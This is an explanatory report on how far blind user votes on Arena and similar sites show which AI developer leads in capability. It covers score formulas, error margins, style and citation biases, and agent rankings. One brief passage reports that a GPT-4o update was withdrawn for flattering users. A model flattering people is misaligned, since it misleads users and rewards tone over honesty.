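# How reliable are user impressions for judging which AI developer leads in capability?

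## What does it mean for one AI developer to lead?

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. People often decide which developer is ahead from impressions, which are judgments of a model's quality based on using it or reading its output rather than scoring it against known answers. On the available evidence, which developer led in late November 2026 depended on the measure. Google ranked first for general text on Arena, a public site where visitors compare two unnamed models and vote. Anthropic ranked first on the site's table for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's tables by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed OpenAI outside the top five in both rankings, but OpenAI's models had some of the strongest results in mathematics.

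These findings are consistent because "X leads" can mean that X has the best released model, the best model for some kind of work, the best product, or the best model that the public cannot yet use.

### Four meanings of "leads"

Leading most commonly means offering the most capable model on the market. Anthropic had a good claim to that in November with Claude Fable 5.2. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reported that the model led the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. It also took 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on average. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had topped the index in late October with 59, at $7.76 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anyone who calls Fable 5.2 the best released model is therefore ignoring time and cost,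 perhaps without noticing. A model's name also doesn't fully specify what is being judged, because developers sell the same model at several settings for how much it reasons before answering.

A developer can also lead in one kind of work and trail in another, even within coding, so "best at coding" is too vague a claim to check. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks agents on more than a million sessions in which users gave them real programming jobs. On November 22, Fable 5.2 was first by a wide margin and Gemini 4 Carbon was seventh. On the same day, Carbon ranked first, by a single point, in Arena's chat votes on software and IT prompts (Arena, 2026). Chat voters read two answers and pick one, while users in the coding sessions watch an agent work on their job and then react to what it did.

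The same split appears in older data. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 135,000 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by prompt topic. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

Leading can also mean having the best product. People usually use a model through a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, files and instructions, and a good harness can make the same model more useful. When Artificial Analysis compared coding agents in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got the top score, 62, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 in Google's tool, Antigravity CLI. Each score reflects both the model and the harness, so it doesn't show how much the model contributed. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which divides work between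 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, came within two points of Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at half the cost per task. A company can therefore come close to the best product using models that other companies trained.

Finally, a developer may lead with a model that it uses or tests but does not offer to the general public. Gemini 4 Carbon was briefly in this position. When Artificial Analysis ranked it first on October 28, Google had opened it only to selected users, so most people who read that Google had taken the lead could not try the model. An outside evaluator did have access to it, but when no outsider has access to a model, no public evidence will show that its developer leads.

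All four meanings apply to a model or a product, so comparing companies requires a rule for judging a company by its models. In the late November text ranking, Google had the first three places and Anthropic had six of the first ten. Google leads if companies are judged by their best model, but Anthropic has the stronger claim if they are judged by how many good models they have. Headline writers usually judge companies by their best model, which is reasonable for a question about the frontier of capability but less so for one about a company's depth.

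### Three families of evidence

User impressions are the opinions of people who have used models or read their output. Arena's votes are the largest organised collection of them. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes one branch of Arena, in which a user asks for a web application, sees what two anonymous models produce and picks the better one. Impressions also come from surveys of programmers, forum threads and expert reviews. In a typical review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) advised readers that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but stands out when a task is difficult, complex or long.

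In a benchmark, an evaluator gives every model the same fixed set of tasks and scores the answers by a stated rule. The Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks.

Usage data are records of people and firms running models or paying for them, such as spending, revenue and the volume of text processed. These records don't depend on stated opinions, but a purchase reflects price, habit and existing contracts as well as quality.

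The borders between the families are not clean. Arena's agent ranking, for instance, uses no paired votes. As Arena first set it up, the site assigns a model to each session at random and then collects five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint
- whether the agent carries out corrections to the user's satisfaction
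- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to call tools that do not exist

A model's score is the average difference it makes to these signals, compared with a model drawn at random. The first three signals are impressions. The other two come from the computer's logs and don't depend on what the user thought. Random assignment is a strength, since it prevents a model from scoring well merely because people with easy tasks prefer it.

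A solved research problem fits none of the families well. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). The result is as objective as any benchmark score, and it means that OpenAI did not produce all of the year's great results in mathematics. But it does not compare models, because nobody gave each of them the same problem, the same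 amount of computing and the same mathematician to guide the search. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what Claude can do with an expert guiding it, but much weaker evidence of how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals.

### Reliability and validity

Any of this evidence can be reliable without being valid. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what people claim it measures. Large numbers of votes make this difference easy to overlook because they improve only reliability.

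Arena's text ranking does well on reliability. By November 22 Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes for it. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were first and second in three weekly tables in a row, but two of those tables must rest on nearly the same votes, since IT之家 listed 4,262 votes for Carbon in one week and 4,255 in the next. The margins of error are better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, scored 1,503 on 84,109 votes, with a margin of plus or minus 3 points. Opus 5.5 had somewhat under a quarter as many votes and a margin of 6, which fits the usual pattern for random error, where quadrupling the votes halves the error. If Arena drew a fresh sample of the same size from the same kind of voters, the score of Opus 4.6 would probably move by no more than a few points.

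Fable 5.2 scored 1,502 in the same text ranking. If that ranking measured capability, Anthropic's newest model would be no better than Opus 4.6, which is several versions older. The other evidence makes this very hard to believe. Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Intelligence Index, and it is far ahead in Arena's own coding sessions, where Opus 4.6 is not among the first fifteen. More votes would probably leave the two text scores about where they are, but those scores do not reflect the ways in which the newer model is better.

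The text ranking could still be valid for Arena's own claim, which is about which model is "best at everyday chat", even if it is invalid for the claim that readers often take from it. IT之家 notes alongside its tables that they reflect users' subjective preference and not a test of absolute ability. The two models may well be about equally pleasant to use for everyday requests, which would fit Mowshowitz's view that Fable 5.2 is worth its price on hard tasks.

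This is partly because voters do not vote on capability alone. Jung and colleagues selected 2,143 pairs of answers to mathematical questions with definite solutions. In 23% of the pairs, only one answer was right, and voters chose it 74% of the time. In 67% of the pairs, both answers were right, but voters still named a winner in 56% of those cases. The percentages are approximate because two AI models marked the answers and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the models agreed, but they still show how a stable ranking can come out in the wrong order.

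Out of 100 such questions, models A and B are both right on 67, only one is right on 23, and both are wrong on the remaining ten, which can be left out. Suppose A is right on 15 of the 23 and B on the other 8, so that A is more accurate. If voters pick the right answer 74% of the time, A gets about 11 votes for its correct answers and B about 6, a net gain for A of about five votes, or less if some voters actively choose the wrong answer. On the 67 questions that both models get right, voters name a winner about 37 times. If they prefer B's way of explaining things and split 60 to 40 in its favour, B gains seven or eight votes, which is enough to finish ahead. The 60–40 split is invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for any number of questions. B's lead could easily be luck with 100 votes but would be beyond doubt with a million, even though A gets more answers right.

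The 74% figure shows that real votes carry information about correctness, but how much depends on the prompts. Jung and colleagues also found more than 1,000 votes on prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of them. It is hard to see how those choices could measure a model's capability. In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that accounts for the factual accuracy of responses as well as voters' preferences.

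### What depends on the answer

Forecasters use the current order of developers, and the gaps between them, to estimate how fast AI is improving and how long a lead lasts. The choice of evidence can change both estimates. 杨 (2026) recounted in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, an article for the Chinese site DoNews, that the top of the text ranking changed hands twice in less than two months. Someone who follows only that ranking will see a close race in which no lead lasts long. In the Coding Index, the gap between first and second place is nearly as large as the gap between second and tenth, which looks more like one model pulling away. Relying on the text ranking could distort estimates of the pace of progress even more. A forecaster who took the text scores of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 as measures of capability would conclude that Anthropic had made no progress over several releases.

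A government that wants to test the most capable models, or to put heavier duties on their developers, has to identify those developers, and the right meaning of "leads" depends on the risk. If officials worry about what members of the public can do with AI, released models and products matter. If they worry about what a developer's systems might do inside the company, or about AI that speeds up the company's own research, the relevant models may be ones that no outside user has tried, so there are no user impressions of them.

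## How does an arena turn votes into a ranking?

Visitors to Arena choose between two answers, and a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns millions of these choices into scores. Those scores determine the text ranking, which Google led in late November.

### From prompt to vote

A visitor types any question, and the site sends it to two models, whose answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for one, declaring a tie or choosing "both are bad". The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses Arena's votes to study how people's standards rise, points out that a blind voter cannot judge a model by its reputation. This is an advantage over forum posts, whose writers usually know who developed the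 model.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the original design. They asked users to choose between two answers because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to score answers to the same standard. They let users write the questions so that the votes would cover what people really ask. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes. Arena now reports more than 82 million across all its rankings.

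Several rules keep the votes blind. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the visitor didn't choose the two models and votes before their names appear. After each vote the site draws a new pair, even within the same chat. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that named a model or its company, since a model can reveal its identity in its answers.

Arena decides which models users compare. Ranking two models takes more votes when they perform similarly, so the original system paired such models more often. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, new and leading models may appear more often than others. Arena reweights the votes so that this uneven sampling does not bias the scores.

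Some votes now come from people who did not set out to compare models. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models, and it began counting those votes in May. These contests tend to involve longer and harder prompts. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two biases in the votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its own company's model had written the earlier part of the chat, even though the names were hidden. Arena estimates both effects and removes them, much as it adjusts for length and formatting with a method called style control.

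### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single score. It assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on D, which is A's score minus B's. On Arena's scale the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A computer looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It uses all the votes at once, so it can compare models that were never paired. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their votes, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, and B beats C by the same margin. A is then about 140 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time.

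Arena originally used Elo, the chess rating system, and switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan (2025). Elo updates the ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. This makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time, but less sense for a fixed version of an AI model.

Only differences between scores have meaning. Adding 100 points to every model would leave every prediction unchanged.

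| Difference in score | Predicted win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 24 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In IT之家's table of the text ranking for November 16 to 22, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 4.6 was eighth with 1,503. With a 24-point lead, Carbon would win about 53 of every 100 votes between the two models, because 1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)) is 0.534.

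Carbon was 45 points ahead of the model in 30th place, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, a lead that corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 56%. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports a similarly small gap on May 4, when 50 points separated the top 50 models. A typical voter comparing the first of those models with the fiftieth would have preferred the fiftieth more than four times in ten. The ranks "first" and "fiftieth" can therefore suggest a large difference in quality when the scores show a small one.

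Ties need special treatment because the Bradley–Terry model covers only wins and losses. The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) does in its ranking of models. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes how, in arena-style ratings, the higher-rated model loses points and the lower-rated one gains them. If a rating system allows only wins, losses and ties, "both are bad" also has to count as a tie, so two useless answers have the same effect on the scores as two excellent ones.

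For the same reason, Carbon's 53% is not its share of outright wins. If 30 of 100 votes were ties, Carbon would win about 38 and lose about 32.

### Margins of error and tied ranks

In the table, Carbon scores 1,527 ±10 and Opus 4.6 scores 1,503 ±3, where the ± ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If Arena collected fresh votes many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would produce.

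Carbon's margin of ±10 follows roughly from its 4,262 votes. If its true win rate were close to 50%, the observed rate would fall within 1.5 percentage points of it in 95% of samples. Between closely matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven points of score, so 1.5 percentage points correspond to about ten. The same calculation for Opus 4.6, which had 84,188 votes, gives a margin of a little over two points, close to the three in the table. Arena lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes. At that minimum, the margin would be more than 20 points, nearly as large as the gap between Carbon and Opus 4.6.

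If the errors in the two models' scores are independent, the margin of error on the gap between them is the square root of 10² + 3², or about 10 points. Carbon's lead over Opus 4.6 is then between 14 and 34 points, and its win rate between 52% and 55%. The lead is very probably real among the people who vote on Arena, but it is small.

Arena publishes a rank spread next to each rank, from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Two models count as tied if their spreads overlap.

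Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fifth that week with a score of 1,506 ±6, or between 1,500 and 1,512. Only Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had intervals entirely above its own, so it could have been third. All five models below it in the top ten had intervals that reached above 1,500, so it could also have been tenth or lower. A reader would therefore have learned almost nothing from seeing it move from fifth to eighth the following week.

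Arena's rule is cautious and treats some models as tied that a direct test would separate. For instance, the intervals of Carbon and the third-placed Gemini 4 Neon overlap, but the 14 points between them are slightly more than the margin on that gap. This hardly affects which AI developer leads the text ranking, because it can be much clearer which company is first than which model is. The top three models were all Google's, and the best model from any other company, Meta's Muse Wonder, was 16 points behind Carbon, with a margin of about 12 on the gap.

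The intervals account only for random variation in the sample of votes, not for the kind of people who vote or the kind of questions they ask. Rankings can also be less reliable when some models are compared more often than others. Researchers at the University of Michigan fitted several rating systems to part of the data and tested them on votes they had held back. They found that Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when models had even numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven. LMArena has since added reweighting to its ranking code to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly. This can correct bias in the scores, but it doesn't make up for a new model's lack of votes.

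### What a single score hides

Giving each model a single score assumes that its strength is the same against every opponent. Suppose voters prefer A to both B and C by 52 votes to 48, but prefer B to C by 80 to 20. A beats both opponents, but B has 128 wins and A has only 104. The Bradley–Terry model puts B about 58 points ahead and predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, although voters preferred A. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of programs that play a card game, reports the same problem in practice. One program had a higher Bradley–Terry score, but another beat more opponents. Neither order is wrong, but they use different definitions of "the best model".

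The type of question also affects the score. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be luck. An overall score averages these topics, so a large share of easy questions will make strong and weak models look alike.

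The ranking also depends on who votes. The same researchers had graduate students at Berkeley act as expert judges for a sample of contests, spending three to five minutes checking the facts in each without knowing which model had written which answer. Ordinary voters had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 76% of the time. Judging the same answers, the two experts preferred it 83% and 89% of the time. On Arena's scale, those figures correspond to leads of roughly 200, 270 and 370 points. The voters put the right model ahead but understated its lead. The researchers attributed the disagreement mainly to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The experts also differed from each other by 100 points, so careful checking doesn't settle the size of the gap either.

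Language divides voters differently, because it can change which model comes first. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from about 136,000 Arena votes cast between April and July 2025. They kept 23 models and the four most common languages, which left 37,109 votes, about 70% on English prompts. They calculated a reversal rate for each pair of models, which is the chance that two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, favour different models. In the five most divided pairs, the rate was between 42% and 47%. For example, voters favoured Anthropic's Opus 4 over Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on English prompts, but favoured Gemini on Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts.

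The 47% rate depends only on which model has the majority in each language, so it does not measure how strongly the groups disagree. The highest possible rate is 50%. The Opus–Gemini figure rests on 54 comparisons in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and five in Chinese, few enough that luck alone can produce a reversal. Even if every pair of models were evenly matched in every language, English would disagree with all three other languages in about one pair in eight, or some 30 of the 253 pairs that 23 models can form. The five examples are therefore weak evidence about those particular models.

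*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* looked at about 89,000 votes in 116 languages and also found that language plays an important part in voters' disagreements. The ranking varies between language families, even for the models at the top. The paper reports that 72% of the votes that named a winner cancel out, because a vote for A over B offsets a vote for B over A. This is weaker evidence, because it would happen even in a uniform population if the models were close in quality. For example, when one model wins 64 votes and the other 36, 72 of the 100 votes cancel.

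Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a maximal lottery, a method from voting theory. It uses the head-to-head results to give each model a probability, set so that a model drawn at random with those probabilities would win at least half of its votes, on average, against any rival. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets a third. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, the result does not change when a company enters a near copy of a model it already has.

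An ordinary maximal lottery still pools all the voters, so the largest group can dominate. The researchers' version, a robust lottery, uses the probabilities that give the best result in whichever group is worst off. Suppose English speakers prefer A to B by 60 to 40 and Polish speakers prefer B to A by the same margin. Picking A for everybody wins only 40% of the Polish votes against B. Choosing between A and B by coin toss guarantees 45% in either language, because half the time the chosen model is the same as the rival and the result is a tie.

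On the 2025 votes, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version spread its probability over four models, from Google, DeepSeek, Meta and Anthropic. When the researchers tested the lotteries on votes they had set aside, the robust version did better in the worst-off language and slightly worse in the best-off one. Some of the gain may come from not relying entirely on one noisy estimate. Still, two reasonable methods give different answers about who leads from the same data. The result is a single company if the aim is to please the average voter, and a group of four if the aim is to avoid failing any large group.

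Arena's public data make such comparisons difficult, because the language of the prompt is the only clue to who the voter is. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a project that paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, and sampled them by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. An analyst can therefore check whether those groups disagree and weight the votes to match a population. But the project covers only two countries, and its voters take part for money rather than because they have a question to ask.

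### Rankings for websites and agents

Arena's front-end ranking, in which users vote on web applications, also uses blind votes and Bradley–Terry scores. Epoch AI notes that a model needs the skills to make applications that are both appealing and functional. In the November table, Fable 5.2 was first with 1,824 points and Carbon was fourth with 1,769. Each ranking has its own scale, so Fable's front-end score can't be compared with Carbon's chat score.

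The gaps within each ranking can still be compared as win rates. The first model would beat the tenth about 54% of the time in the text ranking and about 61% of the time in the front-end ranking. This is probably because a broken page is easier to notice than a weak paragraph, which would fit the earlier finding that programming prompts separated GPT-4 from Llama-2 far better than film recommendations did. But the front-end ranking has fewer votes. Fable 5.2 had only 2,042, with a margin of error of ±16 points, so its five-point lead over Opus 5.5 was well within that margin.

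The agent ranking does not use paired votes. Arena assigns a model at random and does not reveal its name, even after the user gives feedback. The tasks also go beyond building websites. In one week users set 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research and 10.6% planning or brainstorming.

Arena's main score for each model is its "net improvement". Arena first calculates the model's average result on each signal, such as the share of tasks that users confirm as complete. It then subtracts the result of a baseline, which was originally the average of all the models, weighted equally, and averages these differences across the signals, also with equal weight. Recent sessions count for more than old ones.

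Suppose users confirm 62% of a model's tasks as complete, against 50% for the baseline, a difference of 12 points. If the model is also 8 points better on praise, 6 on handling corrections and 2 on running commands, its net improvement is 28 divided by 4, or 7%. This figure is a difference in percentage points, so it does not mean the model is 7% more capable. The arena chooses to weight the four measures equally, so a model can make up for finishing fewer tasks by making fewer mistakes with commands, though many users would care more about the finished work.

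A model's score can also change when other models join the comparison, because it is measured against the average. If three models complete 40%, 50% and 60% of their tasks, the best is 10 points above average. If a fourth model that completes 30% is added, the best is 15 points above average, though its own performance hasn't changed. On November 18 Arena responded by anchoring the scores to a set of established models, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, but Arena's help page of the same date still described a comparison with the average model.

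Arena has also changed the signals. The score for handling corrections used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user complained, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. Since September 30, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. In October, Arena began counting command failures directly instead of timing the recovery from them. In November, it dropped the signal for calls to nonexistent tools, leaving four signals, because leading models now rarely make such calls.

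These revisions probably improve the ranking, but they make scores from different dates hard to compare. On August 13 the top model in Arena (2026)'s agent ranking, Claude Opus 5, had a net improvement of 12.19%. In the November table, Fable 5.2 had 27.44%. Some of that increase may be progress, but the two figures do not show how much, because the signals and the set of models had both changed. Comparisons within one table are safer. Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by eight points, well outside its own margin of three, but that lead cannot be converted into a win rate because no user chose between the two models.

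## What do voters reward when they compare two answers?

Besides correct answers, voters reward length, layout, references and charts, which they can see at a glance.

### Why votes can part from correctness

Many voters do not check the answers they compare, and some would be unable to. In the maths votes that Jung and colleagues examined, people who rejected the only correct answer tended to do so on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Voters could have checked some of these with a calculator, so at least some probably chose without checking.

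Factual claims take longer to check than arithmetic. In July 2026 Arena published an audit in which AI search agents checked more than two million claims from its chats against the web. Answers in the text arena contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors fell at random, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in the harder answers, which would lower that share. A visitor who wanted to vote on accuracy would have to look up about ten claims across the two answers.

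Strong models answer easy prompts equally well, so voters have to choose between them on some other basis. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Search Arena* by running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web access. In ordinary chat, 45% of the 544 votes were ties, and the rest split 156 to 143 in favour of the version without web access. On questions that asked for a fact, voters preferred the version that could search. Web access affected votes only on prompts that called for it, and most did not.

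When two answers are both correct, their style of explanation seems to decide many votes. Jung and colleagues used an AI model to tag the style of maths answers. In pairs where both answers were correct but the voter still picked a winner, the two answers were less similar in style than randomly paired answers. No single style won, though. Half of the winning answers were concise, and 48% gave more explanation than the question needed.

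### Correcting for length and formatting

In 2024, Arena's staff were puzzled that OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high, while Claude ranked low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". Impressions from everyday use contradicted those recorded in blind votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang suspected that style was the reason and proposed style control to correct for it. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, first published their post on August 28, 2024, as *Does style matter?*

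Style control adds a term, S, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + S)/400))

S = g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

D is still A's score minus B's. The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, the formula is:

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the combined length makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) have a z₁ of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a z₁ of 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. Each g is the number of points that voters in effect award for a feature. The computer estimates the g values and the scores together from the votes. It can separate the g values from the scores because a model's answers vary in length, so the votes cover cases where either of the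 same two models writes more.

Suppose A typically writes 600 tokens and B 400, so that z₁ is 0.2, and A wins 57% of their votes. The ordinary formula puts A 50 points ahead. If the computer finds that g₁ is 250, length alone accounts for 0.2 × 250 = 50 points. D is then zero, and style control ranks the two models level. (The numbers are invented.)

Length affected the real votes most, and formatting mattered much less. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with an OpenAI model. The corrected votes were closer to what people had been reporting from everyday use. This is some evidence that the users had noticed something real, though it does not prove that the correction was the right size.

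Style control now seems to be the default for the text ranking. In August 2025 Arena exempted its search ranking, returning it to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores because style affected votes differently there. If the text ranking does correct for length and formatting, they are unlikely to be the main reason Fable 5.2 scored no higher than the much older Opus 4.6 in November.

Style control can overcorrect. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more reliable, in which case style control removes credit that the model has earned. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and said they wanted to run randomised trials to separate the effects of style and quality. Style control can also miss some stylistic influences, since it adjusts only for the features that someone has thought to count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone, with tone rated on a five-step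 scale from very negative to very positive, after the site's staff noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive. Arena cannot rule out that positive answers also tend to be better, so adjusting for tone may remove earned credit too.

### Citations and false claims

Between March and May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on 13 models that search the web and cite sources, and found that people favoured answers with more citations. They then used AI models to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and check each claim against the page it cited. Citations that supported the claim were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations were associated with more votes almost as strongly (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect in either direction.

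Voters therefore seem to notice whether an answer has citations, but not whether the citations support it. The analysis is correlational, so part of the effect could arise because models that search more widely both cite more and answer better. That explains the effect of irrelevant citations less well, since they add nothing to an answer. Answers that linked to programming sites, blogs and social media also tended to get more votes, while those that linked to Wikipedia tended to get fewer, perhaps because people often asked about recent events.

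Arena's audit of claims shows how much this affects the order of developers. For each pair of answers in the audit, Arena works out which answer's claims had the higher average probability of being true. It then fits one set of scores to both these results and the votes, with accuracy counting for a quarter by default. This version of the ranking is off unless visitors switch it on. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's accuracy and its popularity, and called the two "largely orthogonal". As it gave accuracy more weight, models from OpenAI and xAI rose or held steady, while models from Anthropic and Google held steady or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell heavily. These results are from July and do not cover the models that led in November, but they mean that a developer's popularity with voters is a poor guide to how often its models are right.

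Accuracy of this kind is not the same as capability either, because a model can avoid false claims by making no claims. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) compares a detailed answer that is 90% true with a very thin one that is entirely true, and argues that people would want the thin one only when the stakes are extremely high.

Experiments with planted errors avoid the problem of correlation because the researchers know what is wrong with each answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is the clearest sign that fluent, full-length text can make up for factual errors in judges' ratings, although the answers came from much older models.

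The evidence on flattery is thinner. People do not always like it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that the model was flattering them. But someone who uses a model for days is more likely to tire of flattery than someone who compares two answers once, so a single blind vote may well reward an agreeable tone that would annoy the same voter within a week.

### Votes on complete data analyses

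Chat answers are short, and people might judge more carefully when they have set a substantial task and have to use the result. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, built a site where users upload their own data, describe the analysis they need and receive two complete reports, which average 13 pages. The user picks one of the two models and the site picks the other, but the vote is blind, as on Arena. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

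| Model | Score | Comparisons | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,858 | 366 | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,725 | 551 | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,640 | 147 | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,604 | 102 | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,481 | 476 | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,465 | 106 | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1,463 | 127 | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,438 | 465 | 43.4% |
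| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1,411 | 449 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,400 | 463 | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,350 | 527 | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,164 | 297 | 14.5% |

These votes separate the models far more sharply than chat votes do. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points (95% confidence interval 72 to 196), which corresponds to winning 68% of the time. That lead is about three times the gap between first and thirtieth place in Arena's text ranking. The spread is wider partly because DSArena includes some fairly weak models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also ran at a low level of reasoning while the three GPT models ran at a high one, so its last place is poor evidence about Google's capability.

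Users could give reasons for their votes, and did so in 1,751 cases. They chose "more complete" in 61% of these cases, "more accurate" in 48% and "better charts" in 32%. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the ranking from only the votes that cited accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol came first. Opus 5 led among the votes that cited completeness or charts. So even on a single site, who leads at data analysis depends on which qualities voters had in mind, and "more accurate" is only the user's impression.

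The researchers also measured nine features of each analysis and estimated how each related to winning, holding the competing models and the other eight features constant. A report with one standard deviation more figures than its rival had 1.68 times the odds of winning, or about a 63% chance in an otherwise even contest. The associations with winning were nearly as strong for tables and running time. Word count had no clear effect after adjusting for the other features, so these users were not simply rewarding length. More figures can mean a more thorough analysis, but counting them does not establish whether any are correct.

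To find out how people's choices differ from a more methodical reading, Sun and colleagues had three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro) judge 500 of the pairs under the same blind conditions. Each model agreed with the human vote about two times in three. The judges' rankings were only loosely similar to the human one, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

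In a sample of 500 votes, people chose the report with more figures 70% of the time and the one with more pages 69% of the time. The AI judges chose the report with more figures 57% of the time on average, and the gap for pages was similar. The judges leaned more towards analyses that had made more use of tools, and their written explanations stressed validation and statistical support. Across all 2,038 votes, however, people chose the report with more figures only 57% of the time and the one with more pages 50%. A random sample of 500 should not differ from the whole by that much, so the gap between people and AI judges may be smaller on typical pairs.

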